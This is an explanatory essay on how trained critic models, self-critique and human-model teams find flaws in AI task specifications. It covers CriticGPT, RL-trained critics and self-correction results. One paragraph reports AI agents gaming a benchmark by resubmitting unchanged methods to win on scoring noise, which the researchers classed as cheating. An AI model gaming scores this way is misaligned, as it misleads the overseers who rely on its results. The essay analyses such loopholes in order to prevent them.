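# Separate critic models, self-critique and human-model teams for finding flaws in written task specifications

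## What a task specification is and how it can be flawed

A task specification is a written statement of a task's goal, materials, constraints and rule for judging success. Software engineers have worried about these documents for decades, because programmers build what the requirements describe, which may not be what the customer wanted. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are language models that can run code, search the web and work for hours on their own. Programmers can ask the person who wrote an unclear specification what it means, but agents usually pick one interpretation and start work.

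Language models can also serve as critics, commenting on a specification before anyone acts on it. Developers can train a dedicated critic on examples or ratings of critiques, or ask the model that wrote the draft to review it (self-critique). They can also tell a model to exploit or misread the text (adversarial reading), or give a critic's comments to a human reviewer who decides which to keep. Researchers still dispute which of these arrangements finds the most real flaws, and comparing them requires first defining what counts as a flaw.

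### The parts of a specification

Alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to behave as their developers intend, already has real examples. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten more tasks. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had to retrain a small open model to reduce one bad behaviour, such as deception, caving to a user's mistaken belief, or hallucination.

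The agents began from a briefing in five parts: a definition of the failure, an explanation of the scoring, a list of the scored benchmarks, a note about a further test they would never see, and the hard rules. In the hallucination briefing, the goal was a model that stayed useful while asserting only what a source document supported. The materials included the target model (Llama-3.2-3B), a shared survey of earlier methods, and one GPU for about 30 minutes of training per attempt. Under the four hard rules, agents could not access benchmark data or copy training data from a larger model, and they had to submit one model per iteration and stay within the compute budget.

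The metric is the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieves. For each benchmark,

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect one. On RAGTruth, a test of whether answers stick to a source passage, the untrained model scored 0.577. A retrained model at 0.70 would close 0.123 / 0.423, or about 29% of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks, so a method that leaves any one of them at or below its starting level scores zero.

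There is also an acceptance rule, separate from the score. The retrained model is tested on three general abilities, which are college-level knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. If its 95% confidence interval on any of these tests is entirely below the original model's, the method is rejected, however well it did on hallucination.

This is a careful specification by any ordinary standard. It still has at least two gaps, and both make useful examples of their kind.

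### Six kinds of flaw

A text is ambiguous when it has two plausible readings that lead to different results. For programming tasks, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) make this precise in *Clarity Is Not Assumed* by requiring at least one input on which the two readings call for different outputs. For example, "remove duplicate occurrences" from the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 can mean dropping every number that repeats, which leaves 1, 3, 5, or keeping one copy of each, which leaves 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

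A contradiction is a pair of demands that no single result can meet. Readers will usually catch one in a short text but may miss it in a long one, where the two demands may be pages apart.

A specification has a missing requirement when it omits information the executor needs. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Yale-led audit of physics benchmarks, gives an example. One question asks for an electron's time of flight and offers 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds as answers, but provides no distance, speed or timing data. The answer key lists 33 nanoseconds. The model under test replied that the answer could not be determined from the information given, and the grader marked it wrong.

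A hidden assumption is harder to see than a missing requirement because the text looks complete to anyone who makes the same assumption. One question in the same audit is about finding the lowest energy of a lattice of magnetic spins, with all couplings set to 1, but it leaves out the energy formula. Physicists write that formula in two common ways, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. The expert who repaired the question only added the formula. Hidden assumptions and missing requirements overlap, and Ansari and colleagues don't separate them. They count any assumption that a solver needs and cannot infer from the text. The distinction is still useful for reviewers, since authors rereading a draft have a fair chance of noticing a missing requirement but are very unlikely to notice something they take for granted.

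A loophole is a way to satisfy a specification as written without doing what its author wanted. Some agents in the study by Chen and colleagues resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that noise in the scoring would produce a better number; one reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The researchers classed this as cheating, although none of the four hard rules in the briefing covers re-running. They flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and 26 of those were such re-runs. The damage was small, partly because the team looked for re-runs afterwards. One lucky re-run reached the top three of its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

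The last kind of flaw is a metric that departs from the goal. Chen and colleagues wanted methods that largely preserve general ability, but they tested this with 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, which is only enough to detect drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following got worse under the chosen method in all ten tasks, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet every chosen method passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the test as ruling out a collapse. This flaw differs from a loophole because an honest agent working to the metric gets the same result without exploiting anything.

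### A sample statement

The following invented specification contains five numbered flaws, each of a different kind. A reviewer would see the text without the numbers.

> Build a detector that flags deceptive answers by the chat model M. It will run on M's everyday traffic, where deception is rare. You receive the text of 5,000 answers, ten to each of 500 factual questions; M's weights and activations are not available. False answers are labeled "deceptive" (1) and all others "honest"; the two labels are equally common. Hold out one item in five (2) for scoring and train on the rest. Compare your detector with a linear probe on M's activations (3). Use one GPU for at most eight hours per run. The score is accuracy on the held-out data (4). Submit as many runs as you like; the task is complete when one of them scores 90% (5).

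1. Hidden assumption. The labels treat every false answer as a deceptive one, which holds only if M knew the truth. A model that is simply mistaken gets the same label as one that lies, so the agent may end up building a detector of errors.
2. Ambiguity. An "item" may be an answer or a question. If the agent holds out single answers, about eight of the ten answers to each question stay in the training data, and the detector can do well by remembering facts. If it holds out whole questions, that shortcut disappears.
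3. Contradiction. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, and the agent has no access to those.
4. Metric that departs from the goal. Half the scored answers are deceptive, while in everyday traffic very few will be. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive and the detector is right about 90% of each sort. It will then raise about 110 false alarms for every deceptive answer it catches, with a score that looks excellent.
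5. Loophole. With unlimited runs and only the best one counting, an agent can retrain the same detector with new random seeds until one run happens to clear 90%.

The flaws differ in how much a reviewer has to know. Anyone can find the contradiction by reading slowly. Finding the false labels requires some thought about what deception is, and finding the false alarms requires arithmetic that nothing in the text suggests.

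### What flawed statements cost

Yang and colleagues measured how ambiguous requirements affect generated code. They had a language model rewrite the clear requirements of 1,304 small programming tasks in four ways, each adding one ambiguity: a word with two senses, a sentence with two grammatical structures, a phrase with two meanings, or a missing detail. People then checked 1,312 of the 5,216 rewritten texts. Six models each wrote five programs for every text, and a program counted as correct if it passed the original task's tests.

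The share of programs that passed fell by an average of 7.22 percentage points. GPT-4 accounts for about half of the total decline. It lost between 27 and 32 points on the tasks from one of the two source benchmarks, whichever kind of ambiguity the text contained, and such uniform losses suggest some cause besides the wording. The other models lost about 4 points on average. The models are also old, the newest dating from January 2025, and current agents may well be better at guessing what an author meant.

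The researchers also measured consistency, and this result is more worrying. They compared pairs of programs that the same model had written from the same text and counted how many pairs behaved differently on at least one test. On the tasks from the older source benchmark, ambiguous wording raised that share from 14% to 28% for GPT-4 and from 7% to 17% for DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose Chinese model. Each run produces a single finished program, so the person who wrote the task may look only at that program and see no sign that the model could have interpreted the text differently.

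Flawed problem statements have distorted the public picture of what models can do in physics. Ansari and colleagues had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Sol answer 502 questions from four widely used benchmarks, whose own graders rejected 250 of the answers. Physics PhD students reviewed all 250 and found that the question or its answer key was defective in 143 cases. In another 95, the grader had rejected a correct answer, often because it was in a different algebraic form. Only 12 were real errors in physics. When two more benchmarks are included, 19 of 308 rejected answers were real errors.

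The count of 12 depends on reviewers' judgments, and the reviewers disagreed fairly often. Of 196 questions that two people reviewed, 56 received different labels and went to a third reviewer to decide. But 34 of those disputes were over whether the question or the grader was at fault, so only 22 were about whether the model had erred. A bigger concern is that the reviewers could see an AI-written preliminary review, which may have swayed some verdicts in the model's favour. Even if that happened several times, most of the rejections would still be undeserved.

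The count of 143 is less useful here because it includes both bad wording and bad answer keys. One key gives −√2 where the author's own algebra leads to 2 − √2. A wrong key is a flaw in the specification because the key is part of the rule for judging success, but someone who reviewed only the question could not have found it.

Two of the benchmarks allow a closer estimate of how much repairing flawed questions raises scores. In CMT-Benchmark, 50 questions on the theory of solids and other dense matter, experts found defects in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. With the grading procedure unchanged, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61% to 87%. In CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, repairs added only about five points. The model's published score was 32% and its corrected score was 87.5%, but it already scored 82.6% on the original questions under the auditors' own answer keys and grading.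 Flawed text can evidently lower scores by a lot or a little, and the gap between published and corrected scores is a poor guide to which. The problem isn't limited to physics, as OpenAI's audit of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro also found defective tasks.

In these examples a flawed statement made a capable model look weak, and experts could show this because physics problems have answers that can be worked out. A flawed alignment task may do the opposite and make poor work look good. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that many alignment tasks are hard to supervise, so research can look compelling while containing errors that neither people nor agents spot. The detector in the sample statement would be a modest example, with 90% accuracy and a finished report even though it mostly flags honest mistakes. When the result won't reveal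 a flaw in the task statement, someone has to find it by examining the text before the work starts.

### Writer, reviewer and executor

Discussions of model critics often fail to distinguish between the writer of the draft, its reviewer, and whoever will carry out the task. One model can fill all three roles or none of them.

Self-critique is when a model reviews text that the same model wrote. If a person wrote the draft, every model is an outside critic of it, including the model that will later do the work. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the researchers wrote the briefing, so Opus 4.8 would have been an outside critic had they asked it to look for gaps. During the task, each agent wrote a short paper describing its method before training anything, and a separate Opus 4.8 monitor checked that paper against the code. This was self-critique, though in a new session, because the agents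 were also Opus 4.8. An experiment in which a model fails to correct its own mathematics is evidence about self-critique, but it is little evidence of how well that model would review a specification written by a human researcher.

How clear a sentence is depends on who acts on it. Yang and colleagues also compared programs from different models. On one set of tasks, 57% of pairs behaved differently when the requirement was ambiguous, against 51% when it was clear. This is only weak evidence that models read requirements differently, because the rise is small and programs often differed even when the requirement was clear. Still, a sentence that seems obvious to one reviewer may not be obvious to another reader. A model that both reviews and carries out a specification may miss a second meaning at both stages.

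### Counting what a reviewer finds

Recall is the share of the real flaws that a reviewer finds. Precision is the share of the reported flaws that are real. F1 combines them in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a critic returns eight comments on the sample statement. Four match flaws 1, 3, 4 and 5, but the critic misses the ambiguous "item". Recall is 4/5, or 0.80. Precision is 4/8, or 0.50. F1 is 2 × 0.50 × 0.80 / 1.30, or 0.62.

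None of these numbers means much alone. When Yang and colleagues asked models whether a requirement was ambiguous, Claude 3.5 recognised all 164 ambiguous texts in one group, a recall of 100%. Its precision was 50.3%, which implies that it also called about 162 of the 164 clear originals ambiguous. Its F1 was therefore 0.67, higher than that of the careful critic in the example above, even though it called nearly every text ambiguous.

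Results also depend heavily on what counts as finding a flaw. On another group of ambiguous texts, Claude 3.5's recall was 98% when it only had to say that a text was ambiguous. It correctly identified the ambiguous words or offered plausible readings in only 25% of cases, which is the more relevant figure for an author trying to fix a draft.

To measure how many flaws a critic finds, researchers need to know where the flaws are, so they often plant them. Planted flaws make recall easy to measure, but they make precision look worse than it is, because the answer key lists only the planted flaws and a comment on any other real problem counts as a false alarm. The sample statement has two real flaws that are not among the numbered ones. It lists the text of the answers among the materials but leaves out the questions, without which "1912" is neither true nor false. It also lets the agent choose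 which items to hold out, so the agent could pick the easy ones. If two of the critic's four unmatched comments were about these flaws, its true precision would be 6/8 instead of 4/8, and it would have found six of at least seven real flaws. The other two comments might describe problems that do not exist in the text, but the planted-flaw score counts all four as false alarms.

A text that experts have approved can still contain flaws. According to Epoch AI, the CritPt challenges received an average of more than 40 hours of expert review each. Ansari and colleagues then examined 56 of them and found defects in 21. Anyone who plants flaws in an approved specification should therefore have someone who knows the subject read the comments that match no planted flaw before counting them as mistakes.

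## The case for separately trained critics

Developers who train critics believe that finding faults is a separate skill that ordinary assistant training does not teach well. Companies turn a raw language model into an assistant largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This gives the model a lot of practice at answering questions but much less at explaining where a flawed answer goes wrong. These developers expect practice at writing critiques to bring out an ability that the assistant already has but rarely uses.

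OpenAI also had a practical reason to train a separate critic. The company pays people to rate ChatGPT's answers, and as the answers improved, the remaining mistakes became harder for the raters to see. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) presented CriticGPT, a model that reads a question and an answer written in code, then comments on the problems it finds. CriticGPT is old now but still the clearest worked example of the method.

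### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as though they had caught it while reviewing someone else's work. They also had access to a critic model, and OpenAI asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The team did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both models and the researchers to find.

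The same contractor then compared four critiques of the damaged program, three from models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each from 1 to 7 on several questions, such as whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed anything else serious, and whether it contained trivial complaints or invented problems. The last question was how good the critique was compared with the other three.

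Planting the bugs made these judgments more reliable. When two contractors compared critiques of ordinary poor answers, they often disagreed about which critique was better. They agreed much more when they had a known bug to look for. Critics trained without any planted bugs did far worse in automated tests.

OpenAI next trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings, then used it to train the critic with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward model scores each critique the critic writes, and PPO adjusts the critic's weights slightly to make high-scoring critiques more likely.

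Finally, OpenAI added a search that runs each time someone uses the critic, called Force Sampling Beam Search. Every comment in a CriticGPT critique begins by quoting a piece of the code. The search forces the model to start a quotation, samples four continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then forces a new quotation at the end of each of those two and samples four continuations of each, and it does this three times. That makes 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques in all. The search returns the one with the highest value of

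reward score + length bonus × number of quoted passages.

### Finding more and inventing more

The length bonus exists because critics that make more claims find more real bugs but also invent more. McAleese and colleagues found that the chance of catching a bug rose with the number of claims in a critique, and that models which invented bugs more often also caught more real ones.

A larger bonus per comment favors longer critiques. Suppose the reward model gives 1.0 to a critique with two solid comments and 0.7 to a critique with four comments, one of them doubtful. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 1.2 and 1.1, so the short critique scores higher. With a bonus of 0.2, the totals are 1.4 and 1.5, so the long one scores higher.

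OpenAI tried four settings, which averaged two, three, four and five comments per critique, and used the four-comment setting for most of its results. Anyone running the critic can change the setting without retraining it. The researchers say they don't know which balance is best for the people who use the critiques.

Changing the bonus shifts a critic's balance between completeness and precision, but getting a better trade-off between them took training. When the team ran the same search on ordinary ChatGPT, using the same reward model, the critiques became more complete but never reached high precision. PPO without the search produced critiques that were precise but sometimes less complete than ChatGPT's.

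### How well CriticGPT did

OpenAI tested CriticGPT on planted bugs and on natural ones, which ChatGPT had made and a rater had already caught. Contractors compared critiques without knowing who had written them. On the natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human's in 62.8% of comparisons and to ordinary ChatGPT's in 62.7%, where 50% would mean no preference. The 63% in OpenAI's announcement comes from the comparison with ChatGPT.

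CriticGPT also caught many more planted bugs than the human reviewers, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per item, and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' results mostly to short reviews, and to a lesser degree to unfamiliar software libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. They think it is surely possible to find people who would beat the model. A researcher reading a colleague's task specification would probably do better against the model than a contractor reading a stranger's code.

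CriticGPT, the specially trained critic, beat the human reviewers at catching planted bugs, but so did ordinary ChatGPT, so this result is poor evidence for special training. Comparing the two models gives better evidence, because both started from the same GPT-4 checkpoint. The researchers trained critics of several sizes and extrapolated from the trend to estimate that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT at catching planted bugs.

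They call that extrapolation naive, and it applies only to planted bugs, the kind CriticGPT was trained on. CriticGPT's advantage was smaller on natural bugs, partly because it had learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. But the ordinary ChatGPT had also received more fine-tuning than CriticGPT. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount, CriticGPT had better precision and recall even on natural bugs.

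The team also tested the critic outside its specialty, on a large set of answers from ChatGPT's training data. Most were not code, and a first rater had called all of them flawless. When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, they confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters lowered the rating by a similar amount for only 6% of "flawless" answers.

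These two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, it would have found confirmed problems in 6% of the whole set, no better than a second rater working alone. The critiques may also have swayed some contractors. Even so, a critic trained on Python code found hundreds of real problems in text that was mostly not Python, which is the most encouraging CriticGPT result for reviewing specifications.

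In a test on hard programming-competition problems, critiques did not significantly help contractors pick the correct solution from a pair in 20 minutes without running the code. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but they gave the critic only one attempt at each pair. The critic was also an early version without the search, so a later version might have done better. Separately, OpenAI had contractors write reviews with the critic's comments available, and these teams reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic did alone.

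### Critics rewarded for better revisions

CriticGPT depended on people to rank critiques. Many later teams instead reward a critic based on whether the text improves when the writer follows its advice.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, did this for programming problems. One model writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the writer revises. The critic's reward R is 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 if it does not. The critic writes several critiques of the same program, and each gets a credit of

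A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes the critic more likely to produce critiques with positive credit. If all the critiques of a program lead to a correct revision, or none do, every credit is zero and the critic learns nothing from that program.

The writer and the critic started as the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder, so the effect of training the critic is easy to isolate. On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, the writer's pass rate was 7.88% on its own, 8.36% with comments from an untrained copy of itself, and 11.76% with comments from the trained copy. The trained critic also led the writer to break fewer programs that were already correct. An earlier stage of training, in which the critic imitated critiques written with access to the test results, had left the pass rate at 8.36%, so the whole gain over the untrained critic came from reinforcement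 learning.

How well a trained critic works depends heavily on what its reward measures. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained critics on five kinds of task, including summaries, question answering and code. For each critique, a writer model produced five revisions, and a judge model decided whether each was better than the first draft. The critique's reward was the share of revisions that won, with ties counting half. For comparison, the team trained other critics using a judge's opinion of the critiques themselves as the reward. With LLaMA-3-8B as the starting model, an untrained critic led to a better text 75.8% of the time, a critic trained on opinions 72.9%, and one trained on revisions 84.3%. Rewarding revisions also worked better for the other four starting models, which suggests that the critiques a judge rates highly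 are not always the ones that help a writer.

Rewarding a critic only for the revisions that follow its feedback can go wrong too. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on school mathematics. When the critic earned a reward for any correct revised answer, it mostly encouraged the writer to change nothing. The team then set the reward at 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. With these rewards, the critic fixed more wrong answers but still led the writer to abandon correct ones.

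In both cases the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognising the other kind. To fix this, the researchers first rewarded the critic for correctly judging whether an answer was right, then added the reward for revisions. A specification critic rewarded only for revisions could fail in the same ways, approving flawed drafts or rewriting sound ones.

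Specifications, unlike programs and sums, usually don't have correct answers. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, worked on creative writing and research reports, which are more like specifications in this respect. In their method, a judge model reads the instruction, draft, critique and revision together and gives a single score from 1 to 10, based on whether the critique named a real weakness, whether the writer followed the critique, and whether that aspect of the text improved.

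Their controls are useful because any text may improve on a second pass. First drafts scored 72.33 on a writing benchmark. Scores rose to 73.30 when the writer revised with no critique, to 72.88 with a critique of a different text, and to 75.11 with the trained critic's comments on the right text. The content of the critique therefore added a modest 1.8 points or so over revising with no critique. A model assigned the scores, but people who compared 50 pairs of outputs also preferred those from a writer that had been through this training.

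A critic trained like this learns to give comments that one particular writer can use. When Kim and colleagues trained critics for different writers, the critic matched to the target writer helped it most. That target was a small model with 8 billion parameters, and a human author could act on comments too difficult for it. The reward also includes no special credit for a complete list of weaknesses, so a critic can score well by naming one and getting it fixed. Someone about to give a specification to agents wants to know about all of them.

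Other teams have tried to stop critics from earning credit by luck or inventing problems. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a model to find problems in mathematical proofs and adds a second check on the critiques, which substantially reduces invented problems. *EnGRICH* (2026) turns human critiques into general criteria and applies them to data that no human has critiqued. This method could suit specifications, where expert critiques are scarce.

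### Planting flaws in a task specification

None of these critics trained on task specifications. The closest work is *ClarifySTL* (2026), a system that translates engineering requirements into a formal logic. Its developers used GPT-4o to make clear requirements ambiguous, then trained a detector to tell the two kinds apart. The detector does not write critiques. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) covers more kinds of flaw, with ambiguities, contradictions and omissions planted in descriptions of programming tasks. It tested how such flaws affect code-writing models and did not train a critic. Neither project covers loopholes or metrics that depart from the goal.

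To follow OpenAI's method, an editor would start from a sound specification and damage it. For the deception detector in the sample statement, the changes might look like this:

| Kind of flaw | Sound text | Text with the planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden assumption | A false answer counts as deceptive only if M answers the same question correctly when it has no reason to lie. | False answers are labeled "deceptive". |
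| Ambiguity | Hold out 100 of the 500 questions, with all their answers. | Hold out one item in five. |
| Contradiction | Compare your detector with a classifier that reads only the text. | Compare your detector with a linear probe on M's activations. |
| Metric that departs from the goal | The score is the share of deceptive answers caught while flagging at most one honest answer in 1,000. | The score is accuracy on the held-out data. |
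| Loophole | Submit one run, which is final. | Submit as many runs as you like; the task is complete when one of them scores 90%. |

For each change, the editor writes the comment that a good reviewer would make, like the numbered notes under the sample statement. The editor then runs the current critic three times and keeps the change if at least one run misses it. The critic would probably catch the contradiction in all three runs, because the statement rules out access to M's activations only a few sentences earlier. The editor could make it harder to catch by moving that sentence to an appendix. The editor then ranks three model critiques alongside the prepared comment, and the rest of the training is the same as CriticGPT's.

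Someone still has to confirm that a planted flaw matters. *SPC* (2025) automates this check for reasoning problems. One model replaces a step in a correct solution with a wrong one, and another model then finishes the solution several times from each version. The altered step counts as an error only if the original step leads to a correct answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never does.

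A team could do something similar with specifications by giving the sound and damaged versions to several agents. If all the agents hold out whole questions under the sound version, but some hold out single answers under the damaged one, the ambiguity is real. The loophole would show up in the number of runs they submit. But the false labels would leave no sign in an agent's behaviour, so catching them takes a separate set of answers known to be deceptive. The flaws that most need a critic therefore take the most work to verify, and every comparison requires several agent runs. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, had 18,820 programming problems with tests that a computer could run automatically.

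Making planted flaws realistic is harder, because people can plant only the flaws they can think of, and natural hidden assumptions are hard to imitate. CriticGPT learned to skip errors that were rare in its training set. A critic trained on the five changes above might likewise overlook the questions missing from the sample statement. Specifications whose flaws were found in use would make better training material, but there are few of them. One example is the briefing by Chen and colleagues, which set no rule against re-running an unchanged method.

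CriticGPT's format would also need to change. CriticGPT attaches every comment to a quoted passage, and OpenAI says the work focused on errors that a critic can point out in one place. But a contradiction involves two passages, and a missing requirement has no passage to quote. Its training answers were also short, averaging under 400 tokens (about 300 words). The sample statement would fit within that length, but a full research briefing with rules, benchmarks and scoring often would not.

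### Whether strong untrained models are enough

Several of the later studies also compared a trained critic with a stronger model that had no special training.

| Test | Trained critic | Stronger untrained critic |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues: programs that pass, CodeContests | 11.76% | 10.67% (GPT-4o) |
| Xie and colleagues: programs that pass, LiveCodeBench, written by GPT-4o | 33.39% | 34.82% (GPT-4o) |
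| Yu and colleagues: revisions better than the draft | 84.3% (8B parameters) | 82.2% (70B) |
| Kim and colleagues: writing score after revision | 75.11 (8B) | 73.82 (120B) |

The trained critics did slightly better in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, even the untrained model the critic started from did better than the critic, at 35.36%. Training can evidently make a small model as useful as a much larger one, which is valuable to a company that reviews thousands of programs a day. It matters less to a team with a dozen specifications to check, because that team can afford the best model available, and the best models of 2026 are far better than any untrained model in the table.

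Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give better evidence about strong models. They describe the code reviewer that OpenAI built after CriticGPT, which they say was not suitable for practical use. With a default prompt and only the changed lines, GPT-5 already found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. It caught more problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole code base and run programs. Dedicated training improved it again and made its comments less likely to be wrong or unimportant. This is a company's account of its own product, but it suggests that training a strong model mostly improves its precision.

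Some of the improvement came from access to more material, which takes fewer resources to provide than training. A specification critic could have access to the scoring script and a sample of the data. A critic that opened the answer file for the sample statement would have a good chance of noticing that the questions were missing.

OpenAI gave up some recall for precision because programmers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues judge a comment by the expected saving if it is right, minus the effort of checking it and the expected damage if it is wrong. By their count, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments. The balance could be different for a task specification, because catching a flaw early can save days of agents' work, while a false alarm may take up only a few minutes of the author's time. A longer and less reliable list may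 therefore be worth reading.

The evidence for training critics is stronger than the evidence for training them separately. OpenAI's reviewer and its code writer are the same underlying model, trained for both jobs. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) also found that a model trained both to answer and to critique wrote better critiques than one trained only to critique, which suggests that learning to do a task helps a model find flaws in the work.

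No comparison of this kind exists for task specifications. Models without critic training have found errors in medical papers, so they can review prose, but precision may still be a problem. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 called nearly every requirement ambiguous, whether or not it was. Training reduced this sort of fault in code review, but newer models may not have it even without such training. A team could find out by planting 50 flaws in its own specifications and having a subject expert check every comment from the best available model. Training a critic would be worth considering only if that model missed many of the flaws or returned so many false alarms that the real flaws were hard to find.

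## The case for self-critique, and why unaided self-correction failed

OpenAI trained one model both to write code and to review it, which suggests that a team may not need a separate critic. The team could ask the model that drafted a specification to look for flaws in it. The usual argument for this is that checking is often easier than producing, so a model may notice flaws that it failed to avoid while drafting. For example, anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute, though filling it in may take an hour.

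OpenAI researchers tested this idea two years before CriticGPT, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). They trained language models on human-written examples of two tasks, summarizing one aspect of a passage and criticizing such summaries. One passage was a story about a king who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary said the story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting is a video game. Because a single model learned both tasks, the researchers expected it to be able to use the same knowledge to criticize summaries as to write them.

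### Help with finding flaws

Contractors listed every flaw they could find in a set of summaries. Some contractors also saw eight of the model's critiques, and they found about 50% more flaws. When the same model had written the summaries, contractors found flaws in 54% of them without the critiques and 78% with them.

To check whether the contractors were simply accepting bad comments, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Contractors found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with help. The people who wrote the summaries judged 71% of the assisted comments valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra comments were about as good as the rest. Most of the extra comments concerned minor flaws, often something the summary had left out.

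People had written the summaries in that check, so the model was an outside critic. Only the rise from 54% to 78% is evidence about self-critique, and nobody checked those comments against a known flaw. The critic had also trained on thousands of examples. But Saunders and colleagues found that an ordinary assistant model without that training also wrote surprisingly helpful critiques, though less often.

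Self-critique looked even more promising in larger models. Their summaries had fewer flaws, and the remaining flaws were harder to criticize, yet they wrote helpful critiques of their own work more often than small models did. Large models could also use critiques to improve their summaries. But a critique helped more than simply asking for a revision only when the model wrote several critiques and picked the one it rated most helpful. Writing several revisions without any critique and picking the best may have worked even better.

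### Flaws a model detects but does not name

Saunders and colleagues also tried to measure whether a critic's comments convey every flaw it can detect. They had the model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them in two ways. In the first, they asked the model how likely each answer was to contain a flaw and kept the one with the lower probability. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged how serious the reported flaw was, and they kept the answer with the milder flaw.

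They compared the chosen answers with ordinary single answers. Choosing at random would win 50% of these comparisons. A perfect judge would win 75%, because half the time the better of the two answers is the ordinary answer itself, and a tie counts as half a win. The measure is

gap = win rate when choosing by the model's own estimate − win rate when choosing by its critiques.

If the two win rates are 62% and 57%, the five-point gap means the model's estimates contain information about quality that a person cannot get from its critiques.

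For summaries, the gap was positive and about the same size in small and large models, because larger models got better both at writing critiques and at telling good answers from bad. The gap was also positive on a logic puzzle, but negative for adding long numbers and for multiple-choice reading questions, where the critiques were the better guide to which answers were good. Some of the gap may come from hunches. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognize a contractor's writing style and guess that this person's summaries tend to be poor, without noticing any particular flaw.

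A model's estimate that a specification is probably flawed is not much use to the writer if the model cannot locate the flaw. The estimate could still help the writer choose between two drafts.

### Correction without outside help

By 2023, several teams had reported that models could improve their own answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined these claims in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They focused on unaided self-correction, in which a model revises its answer with no outside signal such as a test, a tool or a second reviewer. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then used the review to answer again. It could repeat the review and revision once.

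Huang and colleagues tested self-correction on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA), and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). Earlier studies had reported large gains on these tests, but they had used the answer key to stop the procedure as soon as the model reached the right answer. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the key.

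| Model and test | First answer | Up to two rounds, stopping when correct | Two rounds, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Much of the improvement here comes from the answer key, which prevents the model from ever replacing a correct answer. CommonSenseQA offers five options, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. If it had replaced each wrong answer with a random choice among the other four, it would have fixed about a quarter of them, adding about 6 points to its score. A second random guess among the remaining three options, on the questions still wrong, would have added another 6. The score would then be about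 88%, less than two points below the 89.7% in the table, without the model reviewing any answers.

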